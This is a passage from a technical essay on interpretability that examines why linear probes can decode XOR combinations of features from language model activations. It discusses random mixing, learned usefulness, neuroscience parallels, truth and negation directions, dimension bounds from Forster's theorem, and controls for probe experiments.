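| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three weighted sums are:

- AND = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C
- v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

For example, when only v₁ is active, the XOR sum is 20/3 × 0.15 = 1. When both are active, all three classes in the sum output 0, so the sum is 0.

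The readout for v₁ here corrects an error in *Compressed Computation*, which gives it as 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C. With the values in the table, that formula equals 1 when only v₂ is active and 0 when only v₁ is active, so it recovers v₂ instead of v₁. Swapping the coefficients of B1 and B2 fixes it. The paper's AND and XOR formulas are correct.

This network was trained only to compute ANDs, but a probe can read XOR from the same neurons with different weights, which must be larger than those for v₁. Class A's four sums are all positive, so it is linear in v₁ and v₂ and contributes nothing to the XOR. The interaction comes from the other three classes, with coefficients of −0.025 for B1 and B2 and +0.0125 for C. The signs of these coefficients again follow from the signs of the weights.

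In the actual network, the third active input adds 0.1 or −0.25 to each neuron, which disturbs these values. The readout averages over many neurons to reduce this noise. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the error variance scales as s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of neurons. Keeping the error the same with twice as many active inputs therefore requires four times as many neurons.

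Training stopped producing this kind of circuit when too many inputs were active. With 100 inputs, less useful solutions began to appear when ten were active, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks learned to output about 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which has no interaction term. Whether the explanation applies to a language model therefore depends on how many features are active at once and how strong they are. We can learn little about either from a network with 100 unrelated inputs.

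#### Does the circuit have to be learned?

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. With 10,000 neurons, the readout followed a similar pattern, adding and subtracting neurons according to their weights on the two inputs. Learning the two-valued weights improved the network's performance only by a constant factor. *Compressed Computation* therefore suggests more broadly that a linear readout can approximate any Boolean function of sparse features that a network stores along sufficiently random directions.

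If that is right, this version of the account is largely the same as random mixing. The model only has to learn sparse features and apply nonlinear steps to them, and doesn't have to learn to compute ANDs. Newgas's readout could also handle three inputs by dividing the neurons into eight classes, but the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. This agrees with Shah's prediction that incidental XORs weaken as they combine more features.

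### The same question about neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists were studying linear readouts of XOR-like combinations well before Marks's experiment. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons with mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. These neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions. The mixtures can be linear or nonlinear, but according to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, linear mixtures don't guarantee the advantages of nonlinear ones, and recordings of neurons have shown little sign of linear mixtures.

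As the square of a and b illustrates, a linear readout can produce XOR only if some neurons' responses include an interaction between a and b. Nonlinear mixed selectivity has the advantage of providing this interaction, so the ability to linearly decode XOR is a standard sign of it.

*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* analyzes recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. Neurons with nonlinearly mixed responses gave the population's activity more dimensions than neurons with pure or linearly mixed ones did. The number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so such a population can support many different tasks.

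A population can have this flexibility and still represent some variables in a simple form. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, studied how the brain represents what different situations have in common. According to a summary from the Institut du Cerveau, neurons in both regions represented several variables in an abstract form, and a linear classifier could still decode many other variables from the same activity. Simulated neural networks showed the same combination. This resembles Marks's finding that a probe for *label* transferred well from "Alice:" to "Bob:" although XORs were also readable.

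Researchers have also asked whether random connections can produce mixed selectivity. A reservoir is a simulated network with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the readout. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* tested 1,000 reservoir neurons in each of 30 simulations for an interaction between two task variables, the animal's choice and the phase of the task. On average, 99.9% of the neurons showed a statistically significant interaction. The scaling argument predicts this for a task with only a few variables, because each pair then accounts for a large share of a neuron's input. The percentage doesn't measure how large the interactions were.

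However, in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that simple random models only partly explained the mixed selectivity recorded in monkeys' prefrontal neurons. They reproduced the observed pattern by rewiring the random network with a Hebbian rule, in which the neurons' own activity shapes their connections. In language models too, nonlinear mixing may supply interactions, but learning may determine which features the network mixes and how strongly.

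### What remains after the shuffled-weights test

The shuffled-weights run is strong evidence that the architecture of LLaMA-2-13B and the general statistics of its weights are not enough for near-perfect XOR probes. Nonlinear mixing could still supply the interaction in the trained model, because shuffling both changed how the nonlinear steps combined features and removed the learned features.

The shuffling test does not rule out interference. Interference needs learned attention heads to carry both "Alice" and "not" to the final token, and shuffling scrambles the weights that determine which tokens these heads attend to. The test also does not rule out a weaker form of random mixing, in which training strengthens the representations of the two words but they mix by accident. It also gives no evidence against a circuit learned for another task, because shuffling would have removed that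 circuit along with everything else the model learned.

These surviving versions are hard to distinguish from the aggregation view. In both, no part of the model has the function of producing w, the interaction in the average activations. The probe instead adds up many small interactions while cancelling the separate effects of a and b. The calculation of how many features the probe needs is also the same, because it doesn't depend on what the features mean.

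The two views differ over why individual features vary with ab. The aggregation view attributes this to what a feature represents. A feature for "Alice is contradicting someone", for example, should respond to the combination. The mixing view attributes it to a flaw in how the model computes other things, such as copying the name less strongly when "not" takes up some of the attention. Many real features probably fall between these descriptions. A feature for dialogue might respond to both words because both are relevant to dialogue, but have an ab term only because of where its nonlinear step happens to bend.

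The two explanations therefore make more sense as ends of a scale than as competing theories. Marks's experiment with random text favours the mixing end, because no meaningful feature seems likely to track *has_true XOR has_banana*. The shuffled-weights result favours the other end, but shows only that learning matters. To place the interaction in LLaMA-2-13B on this scale, researchers would have to measure how much of w comes from features whose function they can identify.

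## The view that models compute interactions because they are useful

The aggregation and mixing views both treat a readable XOR as a by-product. Training may instead have favoured producing it, because having the interaction in the activations helped the model predict text. This is easy to believe for some XORs, but for others, including those that surprised Marks most, the model would have to compute combinations before it had any particular use for them.

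### What a third direction makes possible

Shah expected XORs because one extra direction makes every true-or-false function of two features available as a weighted sum. All 16 such functions of a and b have the form f = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, so a later layer can produce any of them this way if the activations contain a, b and ab along separate directions. Without ab, a weighted sum and a threshold can produce only 14.

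The model can't avoid this limit by arranging the four corners differently in a plane. One reader of Marks's post worked out that there are seven essentially different arrangements, each of which makes a different function and its negation unreadable. For example, the model could make a and XOR readable but leave b unreadable. If one corner lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, so AND might be the unreadable function instead. Four points that don't lie in one plane don't have this limit, which is why a third dimension is enough.

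An XOR in the activations is most useful to parts of the model that can only read linearly. An attention head, for example, scores each earlier token with a weighted sum of that token's activations. It can restrict its attention to tokens where exactly one of two features is true only if their XOR is already linearly readable.

The capacity required depends on how many pairs the model stores. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, far more than the 5,120 dimensions of an activation in LLaMA-2-13B. Superposition would help if few features were active at once, but each stored interaction would still add some interference. Shah accepted that a third dimension might sometimes take too much capacity, and that a model might then use two and lose the ability to read every function. His argument is therefore stronger for storing the XORs that later layers often need than for storing all of them.

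### Combinations computed in advance

Marks objected that the XORs he had tested seemed useless. He argued that if usefulness explains them, the model must have learned to compute many XORs in general, including some that never help with any text.

One reader suggested that early layers might compute many combinations of features at once because the model hasn't yet done enough processing to determine which ones the prompt will require. These layers would act like the fixed random neurons in a reservoir computer, and later layers would select the useful combinations. The reader predicted that useless XORs would disappear from models that predict text almost perfectly, or from models trained to be compact. The reader also predicted that deleting the XORs would make a model worse at learning new tasks from examples in its prompt.

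Another reader replied that attention gives even the first layers access to all earlier tokens. This weakens the claim that these layers have no information about the task, but the model has still done only a few steps of computation to interpret the earlier text by that point.

A related suggestion was that a good general representation leaves as few nonlinear steps as possible for later prediction tasks. Under this hypothesis, a shuffled network is a poor test, because there is no reason to expect it to have such a representation. XOR probes should also be less accurate in earlier layers than in the fourteenth, where Marks took his activations. However, the mixing view implies something similar, since earlier layers have had fewer nonlinear steps in which to produce interactions.

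The view that models combine all their features must also explain why they would stop at pairs. A model that computes a XOR b in one layer could combine the result with c in the next. Marks thought the model might need some record of which directions are basic. Shah proposed a narrower hypothesis, in which the model routinely combines other features with *has_not* because negation changes what they imply. This wouldn't produce XORs of larger groups by default. Marks agreed that the hypothesis was sensible, and it would explain *has_alice XOR has_not* even if the model never used that particular combination.

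### Truth and negation

Negation is the clearest case of a useful XOR. To judge whether "The city of Turin is not in Italy" is true, a model has to combine where Turin is with the presence of "not". With +1 for yes and −1 for no, and polarity +1 for statements without "not", the four cases are:

| Statement | Location is correct | Polarity | Statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turin is in Italy. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
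| Turin is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Turin is in Mexico. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Turin is not in Mexico. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each column is the product of the other two, so the statement's truth is an interaction between location correctness and polarity, and location correctness is an interaction between truth and polarity. Which feature counts as the XOR depends on which two one starts with. A model that represents both truth and location correctness as directions must have performed a nonlinear step somewhere, because neither is a weighted sum of the other and polarity.

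Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found both directions in language models. They used true and false statements on six topics, including the city statements that Marks used, each with and without "not". They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where τ is the statement's truth, p is its polarity and μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P points from false to true for ordinary statements but from true to false for negated ones. It is the interaction vector w from the earlier expansion, with truth and polarity as the two features. In the table above, t_P corresponds to whether the location is correct.

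Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. They measured how well each direction ranked true statements above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The general direction scored close to 1 on both ordinary and negated statements. The direction t_P also scored close to 1 on ordinary statements, but close to 0 on negated ones. A direction assembled from accidental features of one topic would probably not transfer so well to another.

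t_G and t_P also accounted for most of the variation related to truth. After subtracting the average activation for each topic and polarity, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. The two directions along which these averages varied most accounted for more than 60% of their variance and closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German statements and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of comparable size.

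These percentages make the interaction look stronger than it is in the unprocessed activations, where the same two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variance. The subtraction removed differences between topics and polarities, and the averaging removed most of the variation unrelated to truth.

Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in six models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, including the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, the model Marks tested. Because the directions appear across models and the information has an obvious use, purposeful computation is much more plausible here than for "Alice" and "not". Bürger and colleagues didn't alter the activations along t_P to see whether the models' answers changed, so their experiments don't show whether later layers use t_P. They list that test as future work.

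Whether a yes-or-no answer is right is another useful XOR. If a text contains a statement followed by "Yes" or "No", the answer is right when it matches whether the statement is true. The film-review prompts of Farquhar and colleagues have the same form, since the final label is right when it matches the review's sentiment. Contrast-consistent search therefore finds an XOR even when it works as intended. Shah pointed out that it would be hard to remove the unwanted XOR with more normalisation without also removing the intended one.

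### XORs with no apparent use

Marks's best example of a useless XOR is *has_true XOR has_banana*, from the experiment with random text. A tendency to combine features with negation doesn't explain it either.

A model might compute a useless interaction, such as an XOR with "banana", as a by-product of a useful mechanism, though this is speculation. If the model often has to match a final answer against what came before, it may have components that combine words like "true" with whatever else is nearby. Those components could produce the interaction with "banana" even though only other interactions are useful.

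Shah concluded that both kinds of explanation are probably right. Some XORs would be strong because the model uses them, and the rest would be side effects. He didn't find the side effects very surprising, since language models are complicated and do many things that nobody understands. Marks was still surprised, because he had expected few accidental XORs and few useful ones. At least one kind had to be more common than he thought, and he wanted to know which.

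Shah's division of XORs into useful and accidental ones is reasonable, but it can fit almost any result if researchers decide whether an XOR is useful only after finding it. Shah noted how hard it is to know what helps a model predict the next token. The division would be more informative if some measurable property distinguished the two kinds. The property Marks and Shah discussed most was signal strength.

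### Why basic features might be stronger

In Marks's plots, the XOR of *has_not* and *has_alice* was weaker than either feature and became visible only from about the sixth principal component. Principal components are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

Both of Shah's explanations predict this. If XORs are side effects, they should become weaker as they combine more features, and an XOR of two features is already one step away from a basic feature. If XORs are useful, they are probably still less useful than the basic features. Large activations usually require large weights, which training often penalises, so a model should use large weights for whatever improves its predictions most. Shah also suggested that a model might store an XOR in superposition with more features, which would add interference.

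Marks had considered a third explanation, that the model keeps a record of which features are basic and uses it to weaken the others. If so, researchers might be able to use that record to find every basic feature. Marks doubted that real models work so neatly. Shah thought no record was necessary, because the difference in strength would arise by default under either of his own explanations.

Marks replied that some XORs, such as truth, are strong enough to behave like basic features. Something in the model's weights must cause the difference, and he thought it might help researchers tell basic features from the rest. He also doubted that explanations that treat XORs as accidental could account for the strong ones. Shah answered that strong XORs are strong because they are useful, and that the accidental explanations only need to account for the others.

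#### Weak features that the model uses

This suggests that strong XORs are useful, but an experiment on small networks shows that weak ones are not always accidental. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one input. The hard output was the XOR of four other inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are true. The networks produced both outputs perfectly, even for lists they had not seen.

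Each feature's only use was as an output, so a difference in usefulness could not explain a difference in strength. Yet the easy feature dominated the last layer before the outputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

The first two principal components showed almost nothing of the hard feature. They divided the activations into two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still got the easy output right every time but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

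The hard feature was weak but still controlled the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activations when the hard feature was true and when it was false. By adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference, they could reverse the network's answer for the hard feature on every input. This affected the answer for the easy feature only when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change than for the easy one, because the activations for its two values were closer together.

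Two causes explain most of the gap. Networks usually learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap. In addition, a network can compute an XOR in several ways:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Different ways of computing XOR use different intermediate features, so the variance from the computation can spread over several directions. Lampinen and colleagues also measured how much variance came from any pattern of the relevant inputs, not just the final XOR. By this measure, the gap in variance between the easy and hard features disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first.

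The preference for simple features isn't universal. It reversed slightly in networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In one set of image experiments, a type of network called a ResNet represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour more easily. In another, networks were trained to classify whether two objects matched, which is the opposite of an XOR. They represented the match less strongly than simple properties such as colour at one layer, but almost as strongly by the last layer before the output.

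Marks's ranking therefore gives little information about whether LLaMA-2-13B uses *has_alice XOR has_not*. A network can rely completely on an XOR that accounts for a tenth as much variance as a simple feature. High signal strength is better evidence of usefulness, because many small side effects would have to align to produce it. But strength also depends on how easily and how early a network learns a feature, as the simple features in these experiments show.

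#### The weights a probe needs

Adam Newgas approached signal strength from the probe's side. In the small network that learned ANDs, *Compressed Computation* compares the weights needed to read a single input, v₁, with those needed to read its XOR with v₂. For the four classes of neurons, the sizes of the weights are:

| Readout | A | B1 | B2 | C | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
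| v₁ | 4 | 8/3 | 4 | 8/3 | 6.8 |
| XOR | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | 40/3 | 16.3 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares. The XOR's weights are about 2.4 times as long as v₁'s, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights should learn v₁ rather than the XOR when both would fit the training data. Newgas offers this as the reason XORs can be readable without ruining ordinary probes.

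The ratio of 2.4 is calculated by treating each class as a single unit, but a penalty applies to the weight on each neuron. The XOR relies most on class C, which contains only about 6% of the neurons, so each one needs a large weight. If neurons in the same class share its weight equally, the ratio rises to about 3.5. The result also depends on the type of penalty. *Compressed Computation* notes that a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights can reverse the preference if the proportions of positive and negative weights in the network are different.

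### What happens when the other feature changes

Marks had a theoretical reason to doubt that models store XORs. Suppose someone trains a probe for *a* on texts where *b* is always false, then tests it on texts where *b* is always true. During training, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so the probe could use either one. In the test, *a* XOR *b* is always the opposite of *a*.

If the probe relied on only one of the two signals, it would score either 100% or 0%. Marks realised that a trained probe would normally combine them, and calculated that it would score only 50% if they were equally strong. In practice, probes often score much higher on new kinds of text, which seemed to conflict with the idea that XORs are present everywhere.

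Shah suggested two ways the probe might still work when a is twice as strong as the XOR. It might learn almost nothing except a, though he doubted this. Or it might learn both, with the signal from a outweighing the reversed XOR, so that it still classified every input correctly but with slightly less confidence. Marks thought that a difference in strength would reduce the problem but not remove it.

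The earlier calculation of how a readable XOR affects other probes resolves most of this question. If a has strength 1 and the XOR has strength r, a probe for a weights them in proportion to these strengths, and its signal falls from 1 + r² to 1 − r² when b changes.

Shah's first way out fails because the probe gives the XOR half as much weight as it gives a when r is 0.5. His second works without noise. The signal falls from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign, so the probe still classifies every input correctly, as it does whenever r is below 1.

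Marks was right that some of the problem remains, since real activations are noisy and a smaller signal leads to more mistakes. The next table assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along both directions:

| r | Signal in training | Signal after b changes | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after b changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
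| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.25 | 99.98% | 8.3% |

When the XOR is stronger, the probe does better in training and worse after the change. In the last row, the XOR is stronger than a itself, and the probe gets most of the test examples wrong.

Shah expected something like the last row if researchers first used normalisation to remove the direction for a, leaving only the XOR. Accuracy should then fall to about 0%. Marks had asked about a probe trained to tell "true banana" from "false banana" and then tested on telling "true shed" from "false shed". Shah predicted high accuracy without the normalisation and poor accuracy with it. Neither appears to have run this exact test.

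#### Many features changing at once

New texts usually differ from the training texts in more than one way. Suppose that several features were constant in training, and that their XORs with a have strengths r₁, r₂ and so on, all along perpendicular directions. The probe learns all of them, so its signal in training is 1 + r₁² + r₂² + …, and if every one of those features changes, it falls to

1 − r₁² − r₂² − …

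An XOR with a strength of 0.1 hardly matters by itself. If 25 such features change, the signal falls from 1.25 to 0.75, as in the example with a single XOR of strength 0.5. If 100 change, it falls to zero.

Weak XORs could therefore cause serious failures when the new texts differ in many ways. This agrees with Marks, who says that probes usually get steadily worse as the test data become less like the training data. But ordinary correlated features would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that XORs are the cause.

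Shah and Marks also disagreed over whether this kind of failure is new. Shah saw a probe that learns a XOR b as another case of a correlation that holds in training and breaks later. He compared it to an agent that learns to value shields in a game where monsters are almost always present, and may keep collecting them after the monsters are gone. Marks agreed that one could describe the failure this way but thought it was harder to prevent, because a researcher can add examples that separate high scores from shields but can't do the same for every Boolean function of every feature.

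The problem is easy to prevent for a single known feature. If b is true in half of the training examples for each value of a, the product ab is uncorrelated with a and doesn't help the probe. Knowing which features to vary is harder. The calculation suggests that only features with strong XORs, or large groups of features that change together, need attention.

#### Marks's transfer results

In Marks's own transfer tests, his truth probe worked well when "Alice:" was changed to "Bob:" but less well when negation was added. The calculation fits these results if r differs between XORs.

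Bürger and colleagues explain in the same way why some probes fail on negated statements. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns a combination of t_G and t_P, and the contribution from t_P changes sign when "not" appears. They found that this direction separated true from false for ordinary statements but not for negated ones. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this and also improved the separation of true and false statements joined by "and" or "or".

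In the calculation, the failure means that r is close to 1. This can happen if the model represents truth along one direction in ordinary statements and along a perpendicular direction in negated ones. If the two are equally strong, t_G is half their sum and t_P is half their difference, and these have the same length. The averages can't distinguish this from a model that stores truth and location separately. Either way, an interaction as strong as truth is difficult to explain as interference.

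The calculation assumes that changing b doesn't otherwise affect the probe's sum. If b's own direction overlaps with the probe's weights, changing b also moves every activation towards one side of the threshold. Bürger and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind, and their final classifier uses the polarity direction to adjust its threshold.

In Newgas's network, the threshold can matter more than the XOR. Suppose someone trains a probe for v₁ while v₂ and all other inputs are off. The probe with the widest margin weights each neuron by how much its output changes when v₁ comes on, which is 0.1 for classes A and B1 and −0.05 for B2 and C. When v₂ is on, v₁ changes class A by 0.1 and B2 by −0.15, and has no effect on the others. With the expected shares of neurons in each class, this reduces v₁'s effect on the probe's sum by only 13%. But turning on v₂ alone raises the sum to 98% of the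 probe's threshold, so a little noise would often cause a false positive for v₁.

### XORs of many features

XORs of three or more features should be rarer and weaker on either of Shah's explanations. If models compute XORs because they are useful, few predictions depend on whether an odd number of three unrelated things are true. If XORs arise by accident, each extra feature weakens the signal. In the mixing calculation, the interaction between two inputs to a neuron was about 0.4 times the product of their weights. If an XOR of two features enters the next layer with a tenth of the strength of a basic feature, its interaction with a third feature is a tenth as large as one between two basic features, and a probe needs about a hundred times as many neurons to read it.

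Because of this weakening, the model doesn't need to record which features are basic. But the weakening isn't a strict law. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks that computed an XOR of four features perfectly, because training required it. A strong, readable XOR of several unrelated features in a language model would therefore be a good sign that the XOR was useful to the model.

There is also a mathematical limit, whatever the XORs are for. It comes from Forster's theorem, which a commenter on Marks's post applied to a purely mathematical question: how many dimensions it takes to make every XOR of k features readable at once. For k features, make a table with a row for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of their values and a column for each of the 2ᵏ groups of features, counting the empty group and groups of one. Each entry is +1 or −1, according to the value of that group's XOR for that combination.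 For two features, with the product ab standing for the XOR, the table is:

| a, b | No features | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that a model gives each row an activation with d coordinates, and that a linear probe reads each column without error. Treating the threshold as one more coordinate, the signs of the whole table then come from weighted sums of d + 1 numbers. Forster's theorem gives a minimum for how many numbers this takes:

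d + 1 ≥ √(rows × columns) / ‖M‖

Here M is the table as a matrix, and ‖M‖ is the most it can stretch a vector. Any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows, so they are perpendicular. Since each column also has length 2^(k/2), ‖M‖ is 2^(k/2). The table has 2ᵏ rows and 2ᵏ columns, so the minimum is 2ᵏ/2^(k/2), or 2^(k/2).

LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so d + 1 is 5,121, which is between 2¹² (4,096) and 2^12.5 (about 5,793). The model can therefore make every XOR readable without error for at most 24 features. The theorem doesn't show that 24 is achievable.

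The same argument applies to a smaller collection of XORs. Keeping only some of the columns leaves them perpendicular, so N different XORs require d + 1 to be at least √N. For 5,120 dimensions, this allows up to about 26 million XORs:

| XORs that must be readable | Most features the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| all XORs of exactly two | 7,242 |
| all XORs of exactly three | 540 |
| all XORs of exactly four | 159 |
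| all XORs of any number | 24 |

The theorem therefore does little to rule out readable XORs for every pair. If a model gave each feature and each pair's XOR a separate direction, 5,120 dimensions would have room for 100 features and the XORs of their 4,950 pairs. The limits also assume that every combination of the features can occur and that the probes make no mistakes. Neither assumption holds for most features in ordinary text. But a model that combined every new XOR with all the existing ones would run out of dimensions after a couple of dozen features, even if every XOR were useful.

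## How to tell an assembled feature from a computed one

An accurate XOR probe is compatible with all three views, so researchers need tests where the views predict different results. Some tests check the probe itself. Others change the texts, remove parts of the activations or trace the probe's signal back through the model.

### Controls on the probe

Even a linear probe can seem to find a combination that the model never stored. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model that stores "red" and "triangle" as separate directions, where a probe on their sum would appear to detect a "red triangle" feature. Comparing the probe's score with the best score that the separate features allow guards against this mistake. For XOR with balanced combinations, that baseline is 75%, or 50% after centring. If the probe doesn't beat it, there is no readable XOR to explain, since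 all three views predict that a readable XOR will beat the baseline.

A control task checks whether the probe is memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For Marks's data, researchers could give each city a random yes or no label and train the same kind of probe to predict it.

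Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. For an XOR, it shows only that the XOR can be decoded from the activations. A probe that sums a thousand weakly correlated features would also fail on random labels, because those features vary with ab and not with the random labels. All three views therefore predict high selectivity.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the model was randomly initialised. A control score therefore depends on how well the activations identify words as well as on the probe's ability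 to memorise.

Newer work tailors the random labels to a shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on activations taken at different positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves only each position's success rate. All 50 probes scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

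A more informative control for XOR would use other XORs. Researchers could train probes for *has_alice* XOR "the city is in Asia" and for many similar pairs, then compare the size of each pair's interaction vector, w, with the strengths of its two features. If interactions come from ordinary mixing, the size of w should rise roughly with the product of those strengths. If the model computes particular XORs because they are useful, those XORs should stand out from that trend.

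#### Fewer examples and fewer directions

Another check is how much data the probe needs. Lee and colleagues describe a measure by Voita and Titov (2020) of the effort needed to reach a given performance, including the amount of training data. But by the earlier sample-size formula, a simple probe's accuracy depends on the total signal and the number of coordinates, not on how many of those coordinates carry the signal. A computed XOR therefore doesn't necessarily need fewer examples than an assembled one.

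Reducing the number of directions before training is more revealing. Suppose a probe with perfect weights reaches 99.6% on centred data. If ten directions carry the whole interaction, a probe restricted to those ten also reaches 99.6%. If the interaction is equally strong in all 5,120 directions, a probe reaches about 55% with ten of them, 64% with a hundred and 88% with a thousand.

A slowly rising curve would count against a single stored XOR, but it would not rule out computation, because a computed XOR can need several directions, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks. A fast rise would not prove computation either, since one "plays basketball" feature was enough for a perfect XOR probe in the Michael Jordan dataset. Researchers must choose the directions without using the test sentences, or the selection will inflate the score.

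### Changing the texts

If a probe relies on correlated features, it should fail when they stop varying with the product. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of sentences with both "Alice" and "not" and on 20% of the others, and a dataset has 1,000 sentences for each of the four combinations. Deleting 125 of the 300 sentences with both words on which the feature fires leaves it firing on 175 out of 875, or 20%. Keeping 875 sentences from each of the other groups, with the rate still at 20%, rebalances the dataset and makes the feature's interaction coefficient zero. Deleting more of the sentences with both words on which it fires would make the coefficient negative.

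The original probe should then be applied unchanged, alongside a probe retrained on the new data. The next table starts from a probe with 99% accuracy on centred data and assumes independent noise. The first column is the share of D² that comes from the suspected features:

| Share from suspected features | Original probe, correlation broken | Original probe, correlation reversed | Retrained probe, correlation broken |
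|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 87.8% | 50% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 59.2% | 3.1% | 76.9% |

Reversing a correlation is the more sensitive test because the suspected features then push the original probe towards the wrong answer. If those features supplied half the probe's signal, they now cancel the other half.

The aggregation view predicts a large drop in the probe's accuracy after balancing, if the researchers have found the right features to balance. The mixing view predicts little change from balancing any feature that researchers can name, but it predicts that the probe will fail on very different texts, because an interaction from a neuron's nonlinear step depends on everything else the neuron receives. An XOR that the model computes for later layers should survive both balancing and the change of texts.

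*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this last prediction. Some parts of a transformer, such as the step in which an attention head copies information, apply a fixed linear map to the activation. The paper proves that any feature read through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context.

The argument doesn't cover features that the model reads nonlinearly. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using a nonlinear output layer instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a quantity or doesn't use it.

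Changing the texts can also give misleading results. Deleting sentences on which one feature fires changes how often other features fire, so a drop in the probe's accuracy might come from those changes instead. If accuracy doesn't fall, the probe may still rely on correlated features that nobody balanced.

### Removing features and probing again

Researchers can also delete the suspected features from the activations without changing the texts. Hoagy proposed a version of this in the comments on Marks's post, which was to disable the neurons and attention heads that matter most for feature a, then check whether a probe can still read the XOR. Hoagy was not very confident in the test, because it might delete an XOR that the model computes, or leave enough of feature a to reconstruct one.

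Removing the identified features takes out too little of the signal when many others carry it too. If 1,500 equal features supply the interaction, deleting the ten that researchers have identified removes less than 1% of D², so the probe's accuracy hardly changes even though the XOR is entirely assembled.

Deleting directions removes more than intended when they overlap with others. Deleting a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w removes a quarter of w's squared length, whatever the direction originally stood for. In Kumar and colleagues' removal experiments, repeated deletion eventually destroyed performance on the main task. Deleting half of all directions at random removes about half of D² on average, and a 99% probe falls to about 95% after retraining. Deleting half of the features in an evenly assembled XOR has the same effect, so the informative comparison is with deleting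 an equal number of random directions.

#### Why a probe's weights don't identify the signal

It would be convenient to choose which features to remove by looking for the largest weights in the probe. But a large weight may only cancel noise, as in the first worked example. Let y be the product ab, and suppose that an activation has two coordinates:

- x₁ = y + e
- x₂ = e

Here e is noise. The weights 1 and −1 recover y exactly, although x₂ contains no information about it.

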